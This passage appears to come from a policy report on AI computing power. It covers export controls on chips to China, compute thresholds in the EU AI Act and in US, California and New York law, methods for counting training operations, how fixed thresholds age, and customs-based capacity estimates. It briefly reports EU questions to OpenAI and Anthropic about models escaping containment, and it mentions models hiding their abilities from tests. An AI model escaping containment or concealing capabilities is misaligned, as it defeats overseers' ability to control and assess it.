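The actual estimate of 2.8 million is about a quarter lower, and would be about 40% lower with a share of 25%. This comparison favours the first reading because it assumes that China would have made no AI chips of its own without the controls, whereas Huawei was already making them before 2022.

But 20% may be too high, because American companies' spending on AI has risen enormously since 2023 and Chinese companies might not have kept up. If their share had fallen to 15%, they would have had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate of what they have now. In that case, the controls would have changed where China got its computing power without reducing the total.

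The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell to China in six months suggest that demand is much higher than this. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the requests exceeded China's entire estimated stock. Some applications may have overlapped, and companies tend to ask for more than they expect to get. Even so, the controls have probably held down China's AI capacity, perhaps by a quarter or more, and most of this effect probably came after October 2023.

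The case that controls also encouraged Chinese chipmaking is fairly strong for the Matrix-2000 and plausible for LineShine. For AI chips, the effect of controls is harder to separate from that of China's older policy of self-reliance. American rules also no longer fully explain why so few Nvidia chips reach China. The 879,000 approved chips would add almost a third to China's AI computing power if they all arrived, but they haven't, partly because the Chinese government is holding them back.

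## How AI laws count computing power

Export controls limit who can obtain chips, while AI laws use computing power to determine which developers must test their models for dangers, publish safety plans or report accidents. The laws set compute thresholds, which are numbers of operations, or of operations per second, above which a legal duty applies.

A threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the total computation in a training run, so a developer can cross it by using computers for long enough. A threshold of 10^20 operations per second applies to a machine once its owner has installed enough chips, whatever they are for. The duties can therefore fall on different companies. If the United States had both kinds of threshold today, SpaceX would have to report the Colossus 1 data center, while Anthropic, which rents it, would have to report any large enough model it trained there.

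| Rule | Threshold | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Training a general-purpose model | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US presidential order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Training any model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US presidential order of 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | A single computing cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
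| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Training a general-purpose model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Training a general-purpose model | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The European Union's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept this threshold, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

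A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must also test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The company can contest the presumption by supplying evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the duties continue while the Commission decides. The company can't argue that its own safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

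The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in detail how to count computing power. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission expects a company to estimate the total before the main training run, since the company has to reserve the chips in advance anyway.

The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Companies with such models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. A model that only forecasts the weather isn't general-purpose, however much computing power it used. The AI weather model on LineShine that Dongarra describes would fall outside these rules.

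The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Keeping a model in-house doesn't guarantee an exemption, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The Commission treats a model as on the market if, for example, a company relies on it internally to provide a service to others.

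In November 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, briefed its scientific advisers on its first enforcement actions (the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. Those questions concerned the models' behaviour, so they don't show how the Commission would handle a dispute over a count of computing power.

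### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set thresholds for both training runs and machines. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and report its safety test results and how they protected it from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

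Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it was in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on activities planned for the next six months. The proposal kept both numbers but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

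Federal thresholds based on speed remain in export rules, such as the 2022 definition of a supercomputer. The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies above a combined score (TPP) of 12 million. At 16-bit precision, that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than 1% of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. The export rule covers much smaller machines because it is meant to restrict certain customers, whereas the order was meant only to collect information.

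California first tried to combine computing power with cost. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100. The cost condition would have excluded such a run only if chips rented for less than about $1.43 an hour, so it would probably have made little difference at 2024 prices.

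Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill but signed SB 53 in September 2025. The new law keeps the 10^26 figure and applies to models designed for a wide range of tasks, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its heaviest duties depend on the size of the company rather than the cost of the run. They apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. These developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.

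New York's RAISE Act began with the same two conditions as SB 1047, but its final version adopts California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, give the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce detailed rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could therefore settle some counting questions that the two states' laws leave open.

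Both laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### Two ways to count a training run

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data, at about six operations per parameter for each training token. Running the model takes two of these, one to multiply by the parameter and one to add the result to a total. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

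Two models in the Commission's guidelines show how much the amount of training data affects the operation count. One has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 operations and puts it above the 10^23 threshold. The other is larger, with 3.8 billion parameters, but falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 operations because it trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

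This method assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of them for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold, while counting only those in use gives 3.6 × 10^24, well below it. The lower figure is the better estimate because idle parameters add no operations.

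The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the chips' running time by their theoretical speed and utilisation. The Commission applies this to a model with one billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100s. It assumes 50% utilisation:

**370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23**

This result looks too high. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would have needed 110 trillion tokens to reach it, three times as many tokens as any other model in the guidelines. Perhaps the chips achieved far less than 50% utilization, or the reported hours included other work. A developer with good records could tell which, but an outsider's estimate from published chip-hours could be off by several times.

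The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer who assumed 40% utilisation would stay within that margin if the true figure was between 30% and 50%. The margin matters most close to the threshold, since an estimate of 8 × 10^24 could be acceptable even if the true total was 1.04 × 10^25.

Regulators rely on developers for these figures. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders. Its signatories pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

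### Number formats

The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever the number format, while American export rules have usually given less weight to operations on shorter numbers. The Commission's simpler approach works fairly well for training runs. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may reach 10^25 operations in half the time, but training the same model on the same data still takes about the same number of operations.

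The number format matters much more for a machine threshold, and Biden's order didn't specify which format to use. An H100 is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again for sparse calculations, in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

| Speed used for each H100 | Chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 |
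| 8-bit | 51,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 25,000 |

The Commerce Department's proposal would have excluded sparsity, but a company could still have argued over whether to use the 16-bit or 8-bit speed. A cluster of 70,000 H100s would have been reportable at the 8-bit speed but not at the 16-bit speed.

California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. The difference hardly matters at present because developers seldom train large models with integer arithmetic.

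### Fine-tuning and synthetic data

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further to improve it or adapt it to a particular use. In the EU, the original developer adds the compute used for this to the model's total. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. If it can't find the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk or a third of 10^23 for another general-purpose model, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

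California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes together with that of the original training run. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the new version crosses California's threshold. Under EU rules, the company wouldn't normally become a provider, because its modification used only 22% of the original compute, although the original developer would still have duties.

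California's approach is better at catching models that several companies improve in turn. But a company can cross the threshold by doing a small amount of work on someone else's model that was already close to it. The revenue test at least exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that AI models have produced. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model doesn't have to work backwards. If a model with 500 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, the work comes to:

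**2 × 500 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 5 × 10^24 operations**

That is half the EU threshold before any training on the data. The Commission counts all of this computing power, including what was used to generate text that the developer throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so developers there could plausibly leave this computing power out.

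The EU count excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also treats distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs, by excluding the compute used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore learn from one trained with 10^26 operations and still stay below 10^25. The exclusion keeps the same training run from counting towards many models, but it makes the total a poorer guide to what a distilled model can do.

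### Training at several sites

A developer that trains one model in several data centers should reach the same total as if it had used one. The Commission's guidelines don't discuss this case, but the hardware method works if the developer adds up the operations from each site. A count based on parameters and tokens doesn't depend on where the chips are.

The cluster threshold in Biden's order applied only to machines in a single data center. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have had about 6 × 10^19 operations per second at each, measured at 16-bit precision, so neither cluster would have been reportable. Training one model on all 120,000 chips at 40% utilisation would have passed 10^26 operations in about 24 days, and the order would then have required a report on the model. The November 2026 export rule deals with this problem by counting data centers together when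 they work as a linked system.

### LineShine and Colossus

At 40% utilisation and the 16-bit speeds given by Dongarra and Pilz and colleagues, the time needed to reach a training threshold is:

**LineShine, 10^25: 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 1.1 × 10^19) = 2.27 million seconds = 26 days**

**Colossus, 10^26: 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2.0 × 10^20) = 1.25 million seconds = 14.5 days**

The same calculation works for machines exactly at the two American speed limits:

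| Machine | 16-bit operations per second | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 35 hours | 14.5 days |
| Cluster at the limit in Biden's order | 1.0 × 10^20 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| LineShine | 1.1 × 10^19 | 26 days | 263 days |
| Data center at the 2026 export limit | 7.5 × 10^17 | 386 days | 10.6 years |

These times assume that the whole machine works on one model without long interruptions. The times would double at 20% utilisation, which may be more realistic for LineShine because little AI software exists for its processors.

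LineShine would not have been a reportable cluster under Biden's order even if it had been in the United States. Its 16-bit speed is 11% of the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second. Its fastest mode, 8-bit integer arithmetic, reaches 40.2 exa-operations per second by Dongarra's figures, or 40% of the limit. Yet it could train a model above the EU threshold in less than a month. Lowering the limit to 10^19 would have covered LineShine, along with every cluster of about 10,000 H100s.

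A threshold on operations per second therefore covers only large concentrations of hardware, including those that never train a model. Colossus would have been reportable even if it had only answered users' questions. But an owner can make up for a slower machine by running it for longer. A cluster just below 10^20 operations per second could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, more than twelve times the order's threshold for a model.

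A threshold on total operations covers large training runs on any hardware, even if they use rented chips or slower machines, or are split across several sites. A run of 10^25 operations spread over 100 days needs only about 2,900 H100s. Total operations are therefore the better basis for duties that concern a particular model, such as testing it before release. But a list of machines such as the TOP500 doesn't show this total.

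Machine thresholds can give governments earlier warning. The EU gives a developer two weeks to report that it expects to cross 10^25 operations. A developer using all of Colossus could pass that total in a day and a half and almost finish a run ten times as large before its notification was due. The chips for a cluster that size take months to buy and install, so requiring owners to report large clusters would give governments more time to prepare.

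## How quickly fixed thresholds go out of date

The compute thresholds in these laws are fixed numbers, but computers get faster every year. A limit that applies only to the largest machines or training runs when lawmakers choose it will eventually apply to ordinary ones. American officials had this problem with the MTOPS limits, which they raised seven times between 1994 and 2002.

A short formula estimates how long a limit will last. If ordinary systems now have a speed P and get faster by a factor g each year, their speed after t years is P × g^t. Setting this equal to the limit L and taking logarithms gives:

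**t = ln(L ÷ P) ÷ ln(g)**

The 2022 American definition of a supercomputer, for example, starts at 100 petaflops. The slowest machine on the November 2026 TOP500 ran at 2.857 petaflops. If last place speeds up by 60% a year, its average since 1993, it will reach 100 petaflops in about seven and a half years. At 14% a year, its average since 2020, it will take 27 years. (The definition uses theoretical speed and the list uses HPL, but this changes the answer much less than the growth rate does.)

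### Growth rates on the TOP500

Growth has slowed at both ends of the list:

| Speed on HPL | Period | Annual growth factor | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | June 1993 to June 2026 | 1.70 | 4.4 years |
| First place | June 1993 to June 2013 | 1.94 | 3.5 years |
| First place | June 2013 to June 2026 | 1.38 | 7.2 years |
| First place | June 2022 to June 2026 | 1.19 | 13 years |
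| Last place | June 1993 to June 2002 | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| Last place | June 2020 to June 2026 | 1.14 | 18 years |
| All 500 combined | November 2020 to November 2026 | 1.42 | 6.6 years |

The 2020 figures come from TOP500 (2020), which already described a "flattening performance growth curve". The top system's performance only doubled in the four years after Frontier took first place in June 2022.

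Pilz and colleagues quote a growth factor of 1.45 a year for the top-ranked system, which is too low for the whole period. They calculated it from *Green HPC*, which gives an average doubling time of 1.87 years for Rmax but doesn't clearly say that this is for first place alone. The figure does fit the decade from June 2013 to June 2023 well, when the top system's Rmax grew from 33.86 to 1,194 petaflops, a factor of 1.43 a year.

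*Green HPC* finds a clear break in 2013. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025) later found in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* that growth since 2013 has matched Moore's law, a doubling every two years. They expected the average listed machine to reach about 130 petaflops in 2030. That forecast is on course, since the average was 39 petaflops in November 2026 and would reach 130 in the spring of 2030 if it grew by a factor of 1.42 a year.

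The slowdown also appears in how long a leading speed takes to become the minimum for a place on the list:

| Machine | Took first place | HPL speed | Last place as fast by | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflops | about 2001 | 8 |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03 petaflops | November 2019 | 11 |
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.57 petaflops | June 2026 | 15½ |

The date for the CM-5 is an estimate from the last-place speeds of 1993 and 2002. If the last-place speed keeps growing 14% a year, it will match the 2011 K computer in late 2034, after 23 years, and LineShine in about half a century.

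That last figure is a poor basis for a limit. It doesn't reliably show what is ordinary, because last place depends on who submits a machine. Benhari and colleagues count only about 100 new systems a year since 2020, so old machines keep their places for longer. Thousands of unlisted clusters are probably larger than the 73 or so H100s needed to match the slowest listed machine.

Seven machines on the June 2022 list met the 100-petaflop definition on theoretical speed. In November 2026, 27 machines exceeded it on HPL alone, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site. That is only about 5% of the list, but 1,500 H100s are enough to reach the limit, and AI companies now buy chips by the hundred thousand.

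### Growth rates in AI

Limits on AI age faster, and a limit on operations ages faster than one on machines or money. These are the growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found or cited for the years up to 2024 or 2025:

| Quantity | Annual growth factor | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4 | 2.6 years |
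| 16-bit speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Operations in the largest training runs | 4.2 | 1.6 years |

The factor of 2.5 comes from a line fitted through the top ten machines at each date. Comparing only the leaders gives a factor of 2.0 a year, because Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, which led in June 2019.

Training runs have grown faster than machines partly because they last longer. The largest company-owned machines became 3.0 times as fast each year, measured in the fastest number format each could use, and the largest runs became 1.4 times as long. Multiplying the two gives growth of 4.2 times a year. Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, since a 100-day run would grow to 18 months within five years and its hardware would be out of date before it finished. Growth in the supply of chips has slowed as well. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026),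 an article for a Chinese news site, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity added each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year. Growth in the largest runs is therefore likely to fall to around 3 times a year or below, and a threshold would then have about two years, instead of 1.6, before the largest run is ten times bigger.

The formula also shows when smaller developers reach a threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose that another developer could then afford a run one hundredth as large, and that its runs also grew by a factor of 4.2 a year:

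**EU threshold: ln(10^25 ÷ 2.1 × 10^23) ÷ ln(4.2) = 2.7 years, or late 2025**

**California's threshold: ln(10^26 ÷ 2.1 × 10^23) ÷ ln(4.2) = 4.3 years, or mid-2027**

A developer with 1% of the leader's resources would have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months of the AI Act's duties taking effect. A threshold of 10^26 would have delayed this by only 1.6 years.

### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

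In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. It estimated that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had taken more than 10^26. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they had reached it.

These counts are rough. Epoch AI gave a high-precision estimate for only nine of the 33 models, and it labelled the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. When a developer published too little information, Epoch AI usually worked backwards from the model's scores on standard tests. On models whose training compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so errors of that size could put several of them below the EU threshold.

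Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They projected the total computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

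The forecast relies on a recent pattern in which each tenfold range of model size has received about ten times as much total computing power as the range below it. Each range has therefore contained roughly the same number of models. The forecast implies about 15 new models a year in each range. Its median estimate of the number of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, for example, rises from 28 to 84 in under four years. When the largest run is ten times a fixed threshold, about 15 new models a year exceed the threshold. When it is a thousand times the threshold, about 45 do. As the largest run grows, the number of regulated models therefore rises faster each year, even if the yearly number of new models in the top range never increases.

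It is too early to say whether the forecast was right. Epoch AI's count of 33 is consistent with it but was made only a few months after it. If the counts rose steadily to the forecast medians, they would reach about 65 models above 10^25 and 11 above 10^26 in December 2026.

Kumar and Manning expected computing power for AI to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, an important assumption that already looks too high. The world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025, and sales are now growing 2.5-fold. If that continues through 2028, developers will have about a sixth of the growth in computing power that the forecast assumes. By the 15-per-range rule, about a dozen fewer models would cross either threshold in 2028. The forecast also leaves out many obscure models because it relies on a database of notable ones, which may partly offset this error.

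Regulators will have to supervise fewer models than these totals, because some models are available only in China and others belong to companies that already have to comply for an earlier model. Even so, Epoch AI made its own projection of model counts and concluded that regulators would need to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

### Other ways to set a threshold

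| Rule | Who gains | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|
| A number that rises on a schedule | Developers well behind the leaders | Developers close to the leaders, if growth slows |
| A share of the largest known run | Developers well behind the leaders | Rivals of a company that makes one enormous run |
| The ten largest models | The developer in eleventh place | The same developer, even if its model is dangerous |
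| Company revenue or spending | Start-ups and universities | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Tests of what a model can do | Developers of large but harmless models | Developers whose models hide their abilities |

A scheduled increase is the easiest of these to write into law, and companies can plan for it. If the EU had raised its threshold 4.2-fold every year from August 2025, the threshold would be 7.4 × 10^26 in August 2028. Lawmakers could guess the growth rate wrongly, though. If the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be nearly five times too high by then. The largest models would still be well above it, since Grok-3 started at 46 times the EU threshold, but many models just behind them would fall below it.

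Regulators can tie a threshold to the largest training run without predicting how fast compute will grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Pilz and colleagues used a similar rule for their dataset, including only machines with at least 1% of the leading machine's performance.

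But such a rule lets one company change other companies' duties. Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models. With Grok-3 as the largest, a 10% rule applied to all 25 at once would cover six. Without Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 would be the largest, and the rule would cover 18 of the remaining 24. One run by xAI would have freed a dozen models from regulation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although those models had not changed. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. A rule based on the average of the five or ten largest runs would depend less on any one of them.

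The TOP500 selects computers by rank, so the speed needed to qualify rises without any decision by its editors. According to OpenNET, the speed needed for a place in the top 100 rose from 21.85 to 22.74 petaflops in the six months to November 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also uses rank to define "frontier" models, which are those among the ten largest at their release, but it defines "large-scale" models by a fixed threshold of 10^23 operations.

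A law based on rank, such as one covering the top ten models, would keep the regulator's workload constant, but the TOP500's history suggests two problems. When China's laboratories stopped submitting machines, slower ones from other countries took their places. An undeclared AI model would similarly shift the legal duties to a smaller developer. Lenovo also once filled 19 places with pieces of one cluster, and a company with several versions of one model could take up most of the top ten unless the law counted them together. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on its rivals' models.

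Rules based on money go out of date more slowly. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year, so a spending limit takes 2.6 years to fall to a tenth of the leader's spending, a year longer than a limit on operations. California's revenue test of $500 million should last longer still. However, it would miss a laboratory that used billions of dollars from investors to train a very large model before it sold anything. Spending is a better measure, but companies that design their own chips or belong to a cloud provider have a lot of freedom in how they price the computing power they use.

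Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach, and the European Commission can already designate smaller models based on their capabilities. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so tests give no warning before a training run. Tests also go out of date, because they stop distinguishing between models once most get nearly full marks. Thousands of models are released each year, and counting operations is an easy way to make an initial selection of which to test thoroughly.

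### Is training compute a good guide to danger?

Every threshold based on operations depends on a relationship between a model's training compute and the harm it could do. Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this relationship is uncertain and changes quickly, so current thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

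Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude measure and that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. But a developer can calculate it before training, outsiders can partly check it, and because more compute costs more money, a compute threshold exempts most small companies. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

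Epoch AI's method for estimating training compute gives some support to both sides. It predicts compute from test scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be unlikely if compute had little to do with ability. But Epoch AI had to leave out less efficient models, because the compute used to reach a given score keeps falling.

Fixed thresholds go out of date because algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the original GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 4 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of what OpenAI used and far below the EU threshold.

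A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. It comes to cover too many models as training runs grow, and it misses more models with any given dangerous ability as algorithms improve. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

Heim and Koessler's first-filter argument answers this only in part. The largest runs also benefit from better algorithms, so new abilities should still tend to appear there first, and a threshold that rises with the largest runs is a reasonable way to find those abilities. But it doesn't address abilities that leading models had two years ago and many developers can now reproduce. If regulators know that an ability is dangerous, they need a test for it that applies to models of any size.

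Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show how short the delay can be. Epoch AI (2026) wrote that models such as DeepSeek's R1 were closing the gap with American models released only months before. R1 is a further-trained version of the company's V3, which according to DeepSeek uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations**

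This is a third of the EU threshold, and none of DeepSeek's models is among Epoch AI's 33. The gap was still only months in late 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. Moonshot published the model's weights in November. If open models follow that closely, a threshold that identifies only the leaders gives governments only months to prepare for a dangerous ability to spread.

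How the Chinese companies narrowed the gap is in dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people who knew the Chinese companies' work called it one of several.

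If distillation is the main cause, Chinese developers depend on access to large models that the thresholds already cover, and the developers of those models could slow the copying by watching for customers who collect outputs in bulk. If better algorithms and more chips are the main cause, such measures would achieve much less. In both cases, the count of operations does not reflect the resulting model's capability, because the EU leaves the larger model's training out of a distilled model's total. Including it would not solve the problem, because a small model that learned from a large one only how to summarise documents would then count as a very large model.

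The objection to training-compute thresholds that has gained the most force since 2024 is that they leave out the computing power a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more computing power for this. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine rules based on training compute. A model just below a threshold could outperform one above it if its owner used enough computing power on each answer. Epoch AI no longer trusts test scores as a guide to how much compute was used to train reasoning models, because the relationship between the two may be different for them.

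The argument for using training compute as a first filter is weakest for reasoning models. They generally start from a large trained model, so training compute still helps to identify the strongest ones. But a regulator that knows only the training total can't tell what a model will do for a customer who uses a thousand times as much compute on each question. A threshold on machines, like the one in Biden's order, would cover some of this use, but it would miss someone who downloaded an open model and ran it for weeks on a few hundred chips.

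## Estimating computing capacity from outside

President Trump revoked the American reporting rule for large AI clusters in January 2025, and most owners publish little about their machines. Analysts who want to know who could train a very large model therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Chips cross borders, use electricity, give off heat and cost a lot of money, each of which leaves some record.

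### Customs records

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, a step that includes joining the processor to its memory. Most of the world's supply therefore begins with an export from Taiwan. Epoch AI used this fact to build a database of AI chip imports, which it released on 27 October 2026 and updated on 12 November. The database combines customs records from many countries with estimates of domestic production, because customs records don't cover the chips China makes for itself.

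Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China had about 18% of the chips by number. (The article also wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution.) If both Chinese figures are right, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

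**(10% ÷ 18%) ÷ (90% ÷ 82%) = 0.51**

That is plausible, since Chinese companies bought well over a million of Nvidia's slower H20s and use a lot of Huawei chips.

China's 10% is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of 5%, which is based on chip sales and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world total, which accounts for more than half of the gap. Customs data may well include some of these chips, because trading in them breaks American law but not Chinese law, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

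Customs codes are a poor way to identify AI hardware. Nvidia classifies its servers under a code for computers and its accelerators under one for computer parts, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that the codes alone are not enough to tell AI servers from cheap laptops. Chips also arrive inside other goods. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, estimates that around $50 billion of US net chip imports are hidden this way.

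*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh 2026) uses a language model to sort detailed US customs codes by whether the products go into AI infrastructure. Such products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them grew 73% from 2023 to 2025, while all other imports grew 3%. But the category covers goods for building and running data centers as well as chips, so it is a better measure of the investment boom than of computing capacity.

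Some declarations are false. For example, Malaysia intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

Two countries' trade records can disagree even when neither country has falsified them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China's statistics show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's own statistics do. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan.

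Many of these machines could be ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so the gap alone is not evidence of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues tried to separate ordinary servers from restricted ones by price. They divided the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. They put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. They also call the public trade data "infallible", which is hard to reconcile with the Malaysian seizure. Their firm sells more detailed versions of the same analysis.

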